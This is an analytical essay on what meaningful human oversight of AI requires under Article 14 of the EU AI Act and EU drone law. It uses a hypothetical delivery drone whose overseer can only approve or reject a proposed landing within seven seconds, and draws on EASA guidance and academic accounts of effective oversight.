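According to *Recital 73* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has operational constraints it cannot override and "is responsive to the human operator". The system should also guide and inform overseers so that they can decide "if, when and how to intervene". The preamble is not binding, but it helps courts interpret the articles.

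A minimum height over crowds would be one such constraint, provided the flight software could not switch it off. The greyed-out options constrain the overseer rather than the software. Recital 73 neither calls for constraints on the overseer nor rules them out.

In the recital, "human operator" almost certainly means the person at the screen, since a company can respond to an emergency only through its staff or its machines. However, Article 3 of the Act defines "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, which does not include the individual overseer. Under that definition, the recital would have the drone respond to the parcel company.

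### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people's faces from a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 allows the two to come from different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks.

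The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the second check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Authorities in these areas are the most likely to fly such drones, so the number of people checking a match could vary between member states. The exception removes only the two-person requirement, so an overseer must still have the five abilities.

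This two-person check is the only part of Article 14 that expressly puts people in the loop. The two people have something close to an approval-only role, since they can confirm a match or refuse to, but do not have to be able to suggest another name. Their refusal is useful because the deployer may not act on the match unless both confirm it. But the Act imposes this check "in addition" to the other oversight measures, so it does not show that approving or refusing would be enough without them.

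### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the minimum contents, which include the system's accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce it, known risks and, where applicable, help in interpreting the output. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures.

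For the drone, they should explain how well it recognises landing sites, how much worse it does in fog and what a grey option means. Article 13 does not mention default outcomes, but a description of the reject button would hardly be complete without what the drone does after someone presses it, or after seven seconds without an answer.

The instructions are for the deployer, which may be a large company. They don't help an overseer who hasn't read them, so the deployer has to pass the information on.

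### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use the system according to the instructions (European Commission, *Article 26*). They must also assign oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read this as requiring both knowledge of the system and power to affect what it does.

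The second duty is stronger than in the Commission's original proposal. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noted in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the words "competence, training and authority" appeared only in the recitals, and that companies using a system only had to follow the manual. Parliament wanted to go further and make deployers themselves implement oversight in accordance with Article 14, but that proposal failed.

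The Act does not define "authority". It could mean only formal permission to reject a landing, or it could also require that employers not punish overseers for using that permission. A leaked early draft was clearer, and would have ensured that overseers could decide not to use a system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The EDPS regards this fear as an obstacle, since operators may hesitate to override a recommendation that could later prove correct. If the parcel company cut overseers' bonuses for every rejected landing, the overseers would have the formal power to refuse but a strong reason not to use it.

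The meaning of "support" is equally open. For the drone's overseer, it might include rest breaks, a colleague to call and a manageable number of flights. Griesel and Matschak note that the Act doesn't state how many qualified people a deployer needs or whether it may assign oversight to outsiders. Unless the drone maker's instructions set a limit, a parcel company could try to justify having one person watch twenty drones. Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's measures.

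Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers must help overseers stay aware of it, partly because of workload. A provider can design a clear screen but can't control how tired the person using it is.

### Must anyone actually oversee the system?

Neither article states directly that a person must oversee a high-risk system whenever it is in use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that a human be present. Article 26(2) describes the people to whom a deployer must assign oversight, but one could read it as applying only if the deployer chooses to have oversight.

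Wojdyło calls this gap an essential defect but rejects the reading that makes oversight optional. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, which must contain the oversight measures, so it must carry out those measures. Some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights and describe there how they implement oversight, which would make little sense if they could skip oversight. He is very likely right, since a stop button protects no one if nobody is there to press it. If the provider included no oversight measures, the argument from the instructions is weaker, and the deployer's duty would have to rest on Article 26(2) and the purpose of the Act.

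### Monitoring and suspension

Under Article 26(5), the deployer must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The deployer must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

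Suspension applies to the whole system rather than to the single flight an overseer usually decides about. Suppose that overseers at a parcel company reject several proposed landings in a month because the drones keep choosing school playgrounds. Each rejection may prevent an accident, but the company cannot simply tell its staff to keep rejecting such landings. If preventing accidents depends on someone reacting within seven seconds every time, the company has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, and it would then have to report the problem and ground the drones.

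### The overseer's own position

Articles 14 and 26 describe what an AI system's provider and deployer must do for the overseer. So an employee who falls asleep while monitoring a parcel company's drone has not broken the AI Act, although they may have broken their employment contract or another law. The parcel company may have broken Article 26 if it scheduled a twelve-hour night shift without a break, and the drone maker may have broken Article 14 if the monitoring screen gave no audible warning.

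A self-employed professional who uses a high-risk system under their own authority is both deployer and overseer, because a deployer can be a natural person. Article 26 therefore binds them as the deployer, and they must make sure they are competent to oversee the system or find someone who is.

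## What do EU drone rules require of the person supervising the flight?

The person supervising a civil drone in the EU is normally its remote pilot, who must be competent, be able to change the drone's course at any time, and end the flight if it becomes dangerous. Remote pilots have these duties personally, unlike overseers under the AI Act. Article 14 does not apply directly to an ordinary delivery drone, so for now the rules for the person at the seven-second screen come mainly from aviation law.

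Aviation law sets no minimum number of options for the person supervising the flight, but some screens that only allow approval would probably still fail to meet its requirements. The aviation safety agency EASA is also drafting AI rules that could address such screens more directly.

### Three regulations and three categories of flight

The EU's rules for civil drones are mainly in three regulations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) covers operations, including the people who fly the drones. Delegated Regulation 2019/945 covers design. Implementing Regulation 2021/664 covers traffic in "U-space", airspace where drones must use digital traffic services that authorise flights, show where drones may go and report nearby aircraft. A company that receives a traffic warning must act to avoid a collision, which could be difficult if its overseer's screen allows only one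 action.

Regulation 2019/947 sorts flights into three categories by risk:

| Category | Which flights | Approval needed | What the remote pilot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Drone under 25 kg, within 120 metres of the ground, normally in the pilot's sight, not over crowds, dropping nothing | None | Competencies set out in the regulation's annex |
| Specific | Flights that break one of the open category's limits | Usually an authorisation from the national authority, based on a risk assessment | At least eight listed competencies |
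| Certified | Flights over crowds, with passengers or with high-risk dangerous goods, and others the authority considers too risky without certification | Certification of the drone and its operator | A licence, where applicable |

A delivery drone that drops its parcel and flies out of sight cannot be in the open category. An ordinary parcel delivery is usually in the specific category, even if an aviation authority has certified the drone.

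For a flight in the specific category, the parcel company must assess the risks and aim to make the flight as safe as manned aviation. Its assessment must consider the competence of its staff and the risk of human error in applying procedures. The national authority reviews the assessment and refuses the flight if the flight is not safe enough. An authority could refuse an operation today because seven seconds is too short to judge an emergency landing. But a company needs no authorisation for such flights if it holds a "light UAS operator certificate" (a UAS is an unmanned aircraft system) with the right privileges.

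The eight competencies include managing the flight path and automation, making decisions, keeping track of the situation, managing workload and handing over control. The list partly makes up for the lack of deployer duties in Article 108 of the AI Act. But it omits the authority and support that Article 26 also requires, so it would not stop a parcel company from punishing pilots for rejecting landings.

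### When is a drone operation autonomous?

EU aviation law defines a remote pilot as a natural person responsible for safely conducting a drone's flight. The pilot either works the controls by hand or, when the drone flies automatically, monitors its course and remains able to intervene and change it at any time. Regulation 2019/947 defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene".

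Under this definition, a flight is autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene, however simple the drone is. A basic drone following a fixed route with no radio link would be operating autonomously. The delivery drone finds its own route and chooses its own landing sites, but its flight is not autonomous as long as a remote pilot can intervene. The same is true of any drone with a working overseer, even if its maker calls it autonomous.

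If the operation is not autonomous, the parcel company must designate a remote pilot for each flight. That pilot must end the flight if continuing could endanger other aircraft, people, animals, property or the environment. If the operation is autonomous, no pilot can do this, so the company must assign the pilot's tasks another way.

Open-category pilots must normally keep the drone in sight, and the legal definition of flying within sight assumes that the pilot can control the flight path. This leaves almost no room for autonomous operations in that category.

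The UK kept the EU's definition of "autonomous operation" after Brexit. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* classifies a drone's automatic return home after losing its radio link as a pre-programmed emergency procedure, not an autonomous operation. That makes sense for a drone retracing a known route. It is less clear how to classify a flight on which the link fails and an AI system picks a landing site that nobody programmed in advance.

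### Is someone with one option a remote pilot?

The ability to "change the course" may give an overseer little control. An overseer who can choose between the proposed landing and flying on can literally change the drone's course, and the definition of a remote pilot does not require either course to be safe.

The words "at any time" are harder to satisfy. An overseer whose only control is the seven-second screen cannot intervene until the drone hands over a decision, so a literal reading of the definition excludes this person. The parcel company would then have no remote pilot on that flight and would have to get the operation approved as autonomous.

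Some approval-only screens can also prevent the pilot from meeting the duty to discontinue a dangerous flight. The pilot can comply by pressing "reject" if the default outcome is safe, but has no way to comply if both the proposed landing and the default outcome would endanger people. This is probably the best argument against a pseudo-choice in current drone law, but the argument is indirect because the duty binds the pilot, not the company that designed the screen.

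### Nawaz's criticism of the definitions

Samar Abbas Nawaz, who wrote a doctoral thesis on EU drone law at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), thinks the rules on human oversight need rethinking. In *Towards regulating human oversight* (2025), he argues that the definition of a remote pilot is problematic, the law's treatment of fully autonomous operations is paradoxical, and the design rules are inadequate. He argues that these weaknesses together have implications for the EU's commitment to keeping humans at the centre.

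The EU drone rules' definition of a remote pilot covers both someone steering with a joystick and someone watching a screen in case something goes wrong, although the two need different skills and equipment. The definition of an autonomous operation refers to a remote pilot who cannot intervene, but a person monitoring an automatic flight must be able to intervene to count as a remote pilot.

Nawaz proposes revisiting the different human roles and the law's "operation-centric" approach, under which a flight's category depends mainly on factors such as where the drone goes and what it carries. Two drones on the same parcel route could be in the same category even if one had full manual controls and the other had only a reject button. The risk assessment should reveal this difference, but whether it does depends on how closely the company and the authority examine the controls.

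In an earlier article, *Regulating Autonomy in Civilian Drones*, Nawaz (2024) criticised the law for treating drones as either fully autonomous or not autonomous at all. He argued that this definition makes the law lag behind the technology, hinders better safety regulation and is inconsistent with the EU's approach to AI. He favoured a spectrum of autonomy, which he thought would better reflect how drones work, and looked at attempts to define autonomy for self-driving cars, weapons and ships.

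Treating control as a spectrum would help with the approval-only role, because the law could then account for how much control the overseer has, not only whether they have any. The law would still need a cut-off to settle who is responsible after a crash. According to PRIO's *Safe integration of civil drones*, Nawaz's project found that new definitions and better design rules could largely address the problems, but that law will have a limited role in regulating the safety of self-operating drones.

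### The Law Commission's case for a clear line

The Law Commission of England and Wales (2026), which recommends legal reforms, came to a different conclusion about the same definitions. In *Aviation Autonomy*, published in spring 2026, it recommended that the UK keep its current definition of a remote pilot, which was inherited from EU law. The Commission acknowledges that this definition sets a high bar for autonomous operations and a low one for remotely piloted operations, but supports it because it covers many degrees of automation while leaving no doubt about who is responsible. Most respondents to its consultation agreed.

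Some of them had imagined a future "flight supervisor" overseeing several largely automatic aircraft. The Law Commission decided against creating a separate legal role, because a supervisor who can override the system, "even if only by exception", is already a remote pilot. It also thought the two roles would be hard to tell apart, and that nobody yet has enough practical experience to define the new one.

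The Commission's phrase "by exception" describes a person who can override the system whenever necessary but rarely needs to. The Commission also describes a remote pilot as someone who can change the aircraft's course at any time. An overseer who can only press "reject" when the drone prompts them has much less control, and the phrase "by exception" doesn't imply that such a person is a remote pilot.

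This would matter more under the Law Commission's recommendation that the remote pilot on a commercial air transport flight should have the responsibilities of an aircraft's commander. If the person at the seven-second screen counted as a remote pilot on such a flight, they would have a commander's responsibilities but only one proposed action to approve or reject.

The Law Commission also considered whether one pilot could fly several drones at once. No specific UK law prohibits this outside the open category, but the law does not clearly allow it either. The Commission leaves the decision to the aviation regulator and calls for additional safeguards. If the regulator allows it, the Commission recommends amending the rules to make clear that one person can be the remote pilot of several aircraft at once. Approval-only screens would probably appeal to companies that want to assign several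 drones to one pilot, since each drone would need little of the pilot's time. But a storm could mean that several drones need a decision at once, and a pilot with seven seconds for each would have little chance of checking them all.

The Law Commission's recommendation on switching between autonomous and remotely piloted flight is just as relevant to the delivery drone. If nobody can intervene until the drone hands over a decision, the flight arguably starts as an autonomous operation and becomes a remotely piloted one during an emergency. The UK's version of Regulation 2019/947 does not address such switches. If the UK permits them, the Law Commission wants the rules to set out the conditions and state who is legally responsible before, during and after the change. The UK government has up to a year from publication to respond in full to the report.

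### EASA's levels of AI

EASA already uses a graded scale, but it applies to AI systems rather than flights. It appears in EASA's Concept Paper on AI, which is non-binding guidance for companies on what future rules might require. The second issue, from March 2024, divides AI applications into three levels according to how much authority people give up. EASA (2026), a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0.

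| Level | What the AI does | What authority the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | All of it |
| 1A | Augments the person's own abilities | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2A | Cooperates with the person and can select and carry out actions | Full oversight, with the ability to override at any time |
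| 2B | Collaborates with the person as part of a team and can select and carry out actions | Full oversight, with the ability to override at any time |
| 3A | Makes decisions and acts on them | Monitors remotely and acts as a safeguard |
| 3B | Makes decisions and acts on them without supervision | None |

At Level 2, the person remains accountable for the operation even though the AI may make some decisions. EASA expects Level 3 to require new thinking about accountability, because the AI has full authority to decide and act. The agency also planned, at first, not to accept machine learning in components that need the two highest levels of assurance, which perform the most safety-critical functions.

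The delivery drone with an approve-or-reject supervisor must be at Level 2 or above because it lands itself. Level 1B is similar in that the software suggests an action and a person decides, but at Level 1 the person also carries out the action.

Level 2 requires the overseer to be able to override the drone at any time. A live view and a permanent control for taking over or landing safely could make this possible, and the approve and reject buttons would then be only one part of the overseer's role. An overseer who has only the seven-second screen cannot override the drone at any time. Their drone fits Level 3A better, because it runs the flight itself and the person is only an occasional safeguard.

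The same drone could therefore rank among the highest levels on EASA's scale while its maker insisted that it was not autonomous under drone law. The maker would also have a reason to present the system as Level 2, because the person at the screen would then remain accountable for the operation and the maker would avoid the unsettled questions about Level 3. An authority should ask for a demonstration that the overseer can override the drone when it has not signalled a need for help.

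EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people need a workable role that includes training, alerts, override and recovery. It suggested asking companies whether the role they expect a person to play is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An obvious case to ask about would be a person who has seven seconds to decide when the battery is low and the wind is strong.

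### How far EASA's rules have got

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and should support the use of AI in the areas of aviation that Article 108 covers. It contains general specifications for AI testing and assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. If the seven-second screen is at Level 3A, the proposal does not cover it.

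Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, but it had not appeared by then either. Drones are likely to be affected, since EASA lists drone manufacturers among the project's stakeholders and the U-space regulation among the related laws. Until the EU adopts such rules, a drone maker can use the proposal as a guide to what may be coming but does not have to follow it.

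Work on Level 3 is at an earlier stage. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two forms of oversight in this draft, both intended to satisfy Article 14. With "remote oversight", a person intervenes only when the system alerts them, very much like the delivery drone's overseer. With "delegated oversight", an independent technical system imitates a watchful human.

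If that description is accurate, delegated oversight is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system. The Commission might still accept delegated oversight for aviation, because Article 108 only requires the Commission to take Article 14 into account. But a technical system cannot be a remote pilot, so if no person could intervene, the flight would count as an autonomous operation under existing drone law.

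## When does approving count as overseeing?

Approving an AI system's proposals counts as overseeing it only if the approver can recognise a bad proposal and refusing it would reduce the danger. Baum and Laux reach this conclusion by looking at a person's place in the decision process, while Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach it by looking at what a person needs in order to reduce risk. The two accounts, both co-written by Kevin Baum, differ in how they treat careful approvers.

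### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux distinguish a gate (a person in the loop) from a switch (a person on the loop) by asking whether there would be any output without the person. They call the gate's role "constitutive", because the person is part of how the decision is made, and the switch's role "corrective".

A mandatory sign-off is a gate even if nobody has ever withheld approval. Someone who watches a system and decides not to intervene is a switch, because the output would have taken effect without that person's approval. Baum and Laux don't regard such watching as idle, because the person would have stopped a defective output.

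The automation scale on which they find this distinction has ten levels, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published it in 2000. These are the middle levels, applied to the delivery drone:

| Level | What the computer does | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | Proposes a landing site and leaves the landing to the overseer |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Lands once the overseer presses "approve" |
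| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Lands after seven seconds unless the overseer presses "reject" |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Lands and reports its position |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 removes the need for the overseer to approve each landing. Landings then go ahead by default, and the overseer affects only the ones they stop.

Whether someone is a gate or a switch also depends on which process you look at. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver to confirm each lane change but sets its own route around traffic. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to be either.

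This is harder with a drone, because it can't wait indefinitely as a loan application can. Suppose the overseer doesn't approve a landing and the drone flies on. The overseer was a gate for that landing, since the drone would not have landed there without approval. But for the flight as a whole the overseer was more like a switch, because the drone would fly on by default unless the overseer approved the landing. A drone maker could therefore call the same button a gate or a switch, and a regulator couldn't tell from either description whether the overseer could have prevented an accident.

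### Why routine approval fails

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the role and able to "consciously monitor operations and intervene, if necessary", so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They conclude that oversight is always corrective. A person acting as an overseer is not a necessary link in the decision chain and can intervene without taking part in every decision.

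Routine approvers don't meet this definition because they aren't consciously monitoring anything. They are also part of the process that needs checking. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts the same taxonomy, states that a gate people routinely pass supplies "no oversight at all".

Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 of the AI Act with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The natural way to satisfy that wording is to require a person's approval before each decision takes effect, and a bank could do so with an employee who clicks through every case. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person who can intervene in the system may protect people better.

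Baum and Laux's argument against careless approval is convincing, but it is less clear that they are right that a required approver can never be an overseer in that role. A bank employee whose approval is required for every loan might read each file properly and send back the bad ones. This employee is prepared, pays attention and reduces risk, and nothing in the definition excludes them merely because no loan can go through without them. The exclusion seems to come from what Baum and Laux take "oversight" to mean.

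They could reply that the employee has two roles, approver and overseer, since they accept that one person can hold both. In that case, the disagreement about careful approvers is mostly about what to call them.

Other papers use the labels differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) counts both arrangements as oversight and associates "on the loop" with low-risk systems, which would make a switch the lighter safeguard. *Metis AI* (2026), which is about tasks that depend on human judgment and relationships, calls people "constitutive" when they do the task themselves with the AI's support. It classes reviewing and approving as merely supervisory and inadequate for such tasks. Baum and Laux would call a required approver constitutive and *Metis AI* would not, but both are critical of approval as a safeguard.

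### One person in two roles

Combining the roles of approver and overseer creates a conflict of interest. Baum and Laux describe a required approver as an actor within the process, because the process can't work unless the approver acts. The role keeps people engaged and familiar with the system, but they can lose the critical distance that oversight needs.

Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite candidates who appear less suitable, the manager cannot do both jobs well. A drone's overseer could have a similar problem if the parcel company also expects them to keep deliveries on schedule, because every rejected landing may count against them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out the same conflict with AI agents that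 carry out tasks on a computer. When an agent asks its user for permission, the user wants the task finished and is also supposed to check it.

Having one person both do a task and oversee it can still work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two roles but allows one person to have a part in both. Its example is a radiologist who uses an AI tool to read scans, overrides the tool's mistakes and reports recurring errors to others. Baum and Laux, who co-wrote that paper, likewise treat the conflict between the roles as a design problem. They suggest adding independent overseers at other levels or showing people where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

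The radiologist, however, can look at the scan and form their own opinion, whereas the drone's overseer may have little information beyond what the drone has selected. Baum and Laux hold that an effective overseer must be able to assess the system at least partly independently of it. Someone who knows the landing site only through the drone's assessment can hardly check that assessment.

### The four conditions of effective oversight

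Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can do this reliably if they meet four conditions: causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know about the risk and the action), self-control (they are able to carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to carry it out).

Sterz and colleagues regard someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control as morally responsible for the outcome. They therefore sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All of these are matters of degree, and an overseer counts as effective if they are effective enough for the context. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough.

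Their paper is also meant for judging how effective an instance of oversight is, and they say it is less helpful for deciding whether something is oversight at all, which is the question Baum and Laux address. So the careful bank employee can be fully effective by their account and still, as an approver, not count as an overseer by Baum and Laux's.

**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot might need a stop button or manual controls. For software that recommends university applicants, it might be enough that the person can ignore a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues don't require many options, so an approval-only drone overseer could have enough causal power with one button, provided pressing it leads to something safer than the drone's proposal.

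Time pressure can remove this power. If an option is available for only a split second, the overseer may not manage to press the button. The drone's screen allows seven seconds, which is enough to press a button, so the time limit restricts what the overseer can find out more than it restricts their ability to respond.

**Epistemic access** means sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including the risks, the possible interventions and their likely effects. The drone's overseer needs to know whether the proposed landing is dangerous and what the drone will do if the landing is rejected, because the overseer is choosing between the two. Someone who knows that the landing site is poor, but not that the drone would otherwise fly on with an empty battery, could easily make things worse by rejecting the landing.

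The interface can make this comparison harder. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, an alarm sounded ten seconds before the options appeared, but the video disappeared when they did, so participants had to remember what it had shown. A real overseer with the same display would have trouble checking a landing site against the video.

**Self-control** means that the overseer can decide on any course of action open to them and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues count even someone who hits a robot's stop button by reflex, milliseconds before the robot would have injured a worker, as in control of their action. Boredom threatens a drone overseer's self-control. If the drones fly for weeks without trouble, an ordinary person's mind will wander, and they may be thinking about something else when the alarm sounds. Tiredness has a similar effect.

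**Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests. An overseer clearly lacks them if, out of racism, they override a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. The drone overseers are more likely to fail in less dramatic ways. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may accept an output they doubt because they fear they couldn't justify overriding it. If the parcel company asks for a report only after a rejection, its overseers have a reason to approve.

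People may also intervene for the wrong reasons. Sterz and colleagues warn that in a badly designed job, some people override outputs to feel needed. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose main work was to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. The officers began to manipulate the data to influence the result, which gave them some causal power, but not through any oversight measure the bank had designed.

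Training, rest and a better display could improve the drone overseer's knowledge, attention and motivation. But they wouldn't give the overseer causal power if both buttons lead to a crash, because even an alert and well-informed person couldn't prevent it.

### Why pseudo-choices do not count

Sterz and colleagues call the alternatives in a pseudo-choice "pseudo-options". Examples include a stop button that doesn't work and a decision that the workplace ignores by default. These give the overseer no causal power, so they can't make oversight effective.

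They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line for no reason. If an overseer rejects a drone's landing, the drone might go to a muddy field an hour's drive away, with the parcel undelivered. The company would dislike that, but the overseer would still have had a real choice, because nobody would have been hurt.

In their second report on the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues apply the idea to refusal. Participants could reject every action on the screen but seldom did, probably, the researchers think, because doing so could not resolve the emergency. They also warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices so that overseers appear to still have a choice.

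Adding a second action to choose from would not necessarily solve the problem. Faas and colleagues write that if the software left one suitable and one unsuitable action, oversight would be ineffective and holding the person responsible would be unreasonable. That seems too strong as a general rule, because the second action is a pseudo-choice only if it could never be the better one. If the software can be wrong about which action is suitable, and the overseer can tell when it is, choosing between the two is the kind of decision oversight is for.

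A pseudo-choice can be worse than no choice because it makes the person look responsible. According to Gaube and colleagues, the most serious failure of badly designed oversight is that people can be responsible for preventing harm without having the agency to do it, which creates an illusion of human control. After a crash, the drone's log would show that a person had pressed "approve", but it might not show that "reject" would have caused a crash too.

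### What happens after "reject"

Gaube and colleagues distinguish an overseer's capability, which includes skill and authority, from whether intervening is feasible in a given situation. A trained overseer with full authority to press "reject" may still have no feasible intervention. In an approval-only role, whether intervening is feasible depends on the default outcome.

| Situation | What happens after a refusal | Is refusal a real power? |
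|---|---|---|
| A bank employee refuses a loan recommendation | The application goes to a colleague for review | Yes, if the colleague can change the decision |
| A drone's overseer rejects a landing with the battery nearly empty | The drone flies on and probably crashes | No, unless the crash would endanger fewer people than the landing |
| A drone's overseer rejects a landing near a clear field | The drone lands in the field | Yes |
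| A drone's overseer rejects a landing in calm air with plenty of charge | The drone hovers and waits | Yes, until the battery runs low |

All four people have the same two buttons. The bank employee can usually refuse without knowing the right answer, because a refusal gives someone time to find it. But if the reviewer just runs the same software again and accepts the same result, the refusal only delays the decision.

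Refusal may also protect against only one kind of mistake. If the software recommends a loan that the customer can't afford, an employee who refuses the recommendation prevents the harm for as long as the review lasts. But if the software wrongly recommends turning a customer down, refusing doesn't give the customer the loan. The employee would need the power to grant it, or access to a reviewer who can.

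Whether the overseer of the drone with a nearly empty battery has a real choice depends on which harm you count. Suppose the drone proposes to land on a busy road, and flying on would take it over a river before the battery fails. Rejecting the landing would destroy the drone but might save someone's life. Oversight under the AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so this would be a real choice even though the drone is lost either way. It would be a pseudo-choice if the drone were certain to come down in a crowd whichever button the overseer pressed.

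Hovering is safe only while the battery lasts, so the button can become more or less useful during a flight without any change on the screen. An overseer who doesn't know what "reject" will do at a given moment lacks epistemic access, even when refusing would work.

Refusing and doing nothing can also have different results. A drone might land in the clear field if the overseer rejects its proposal, but carry out the proposal if nobody answers within seven seconds. The overseer could then change what the drone does only by paying attention.

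The distinction between gates and switches can't separate the drone that lands in a field from the one that flies on and crashes, because the overseer might be a gate for the proposed landing in both cases. Baum and Laux could separate them only through the rest of their definition, which requires that the overseer be able to reduce risk substantially. Causal power separates them more directly. But neither account has a threshold for borderline cases, such as a drone whose default landing would injure someone only slightly less often than the landings it proposes.

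### The case for approval roles

The clear advantage of a gate is that each case has to wait for a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control. It recommends gates for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people, and lighter supervision for other decisions.

An early drone simulation shows why the delay can be worthwhile. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes a simulation in which each operator managed four military drones with different levels of automated support. At the highest level, called management by exception, the system acted unless the operator objected. This level gave the best results on several measures, but drones also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. A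 switch can therefore improve average performance while allowing more irreversible errors. The simulation is old and its task was unlike parcel delivery, so it doesn't prove that gates are safer in general.

People at a switch also have to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem in a planned air traffic control system that would have let pilots choose more of their own flight paths. Controllers who intervened early would find it hard to justify doing so because nothing had gone wrong yet, but if they waited until the problem was obvious, they might have too little time to solve it. A gate avoids part of this dilemma because the system has to stop and wait for approval.

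When the default outcome is safe, an approval-only role also frees the overseer from having to find a better plan. A person who sees children on the proposed landing site can press "reject" without knowing where else the drone could land. If the same person had to compare six actions in seven seconds, they might choose a worse one. A single proposal with a reject button could therefore be a sensible design for a drone that can reliably reach clear ground by itself.

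Worries about irreversible mistakes can also favour giving the person more control than approval does. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, advises that for tasks with greater risk and uncertainty, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action. On the ten-level scale, which the chapter reproduces, that is one level below acting on approval. The person would carry out the action themselves and could choose a different one. The chapter also requires automated systems to allow manual control and preserve safe operation if the automation fails. An overseer who can only approve or reject an emergency landing does not have manual control.

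Baum and Laux could answer the case for gates by saying that a gate guarantees a response, but the person may respond without thinking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concedes that people start to rubber-stamp when they have many cases to approve. But it adds that people at a switch lose vigilance too, so this reply doesn't show that switches are better.

A stronger reply is that a gate covers only the decisions the system submits to it. If a drone mistakes a playground for an empty field and sends no prompt, an overseer who only answers prompts has no chance to refuse.

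Baum and Laux could still accept that someone who examines each proposal and can trigger a safe landing by refusing it is both an approver and an overseer. They would say the person oversees the drone because they can refuse a proposal, not because their approval is required. If the drone maker removed the "approve" button but let the person order a safe landing at any point in the flight, that person could still oversee the drone. If it kept both buttons but made the drone fly on after every rejection, the drone would still need the person's approval to land, but the person could no longer prevent a crash when the battery was running out.

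## How much real choice does the law require an overseer to have?

The AI Act does not set a minimum number of options for an overseer. Article 14 can be read either way on whether the overseer needs at least one option that could prevent the harm. On the narrow reading, working controls to approve, reject and stop are enough, while the demanding reading also requires that those controls be able to change the outcome. The demanding reading is more convincing, as long as it requires only alternatives that a provider could reasonably build.

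Article 14 does not apply directly to delivery drones, so to test the two readings on the seven-second screen, suppose the Commission has copied the article unchanged into an aviation rule.

### The narrow reading

The narrow reading has three premises:

1. Article 14 is a design duty. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, but does not have to guarantee that they will succeed.
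2. The provider must enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so some systems can give the overseer less control than others.
3. Pressing "reject" counts as disregarding the output, and the AI Act does not require the overseer to have anything to put in its place.

If all three are right, the drone maker can comply by adding a stop button alongside its approve and reject buttons, even if on some flights none of the buttons would help.

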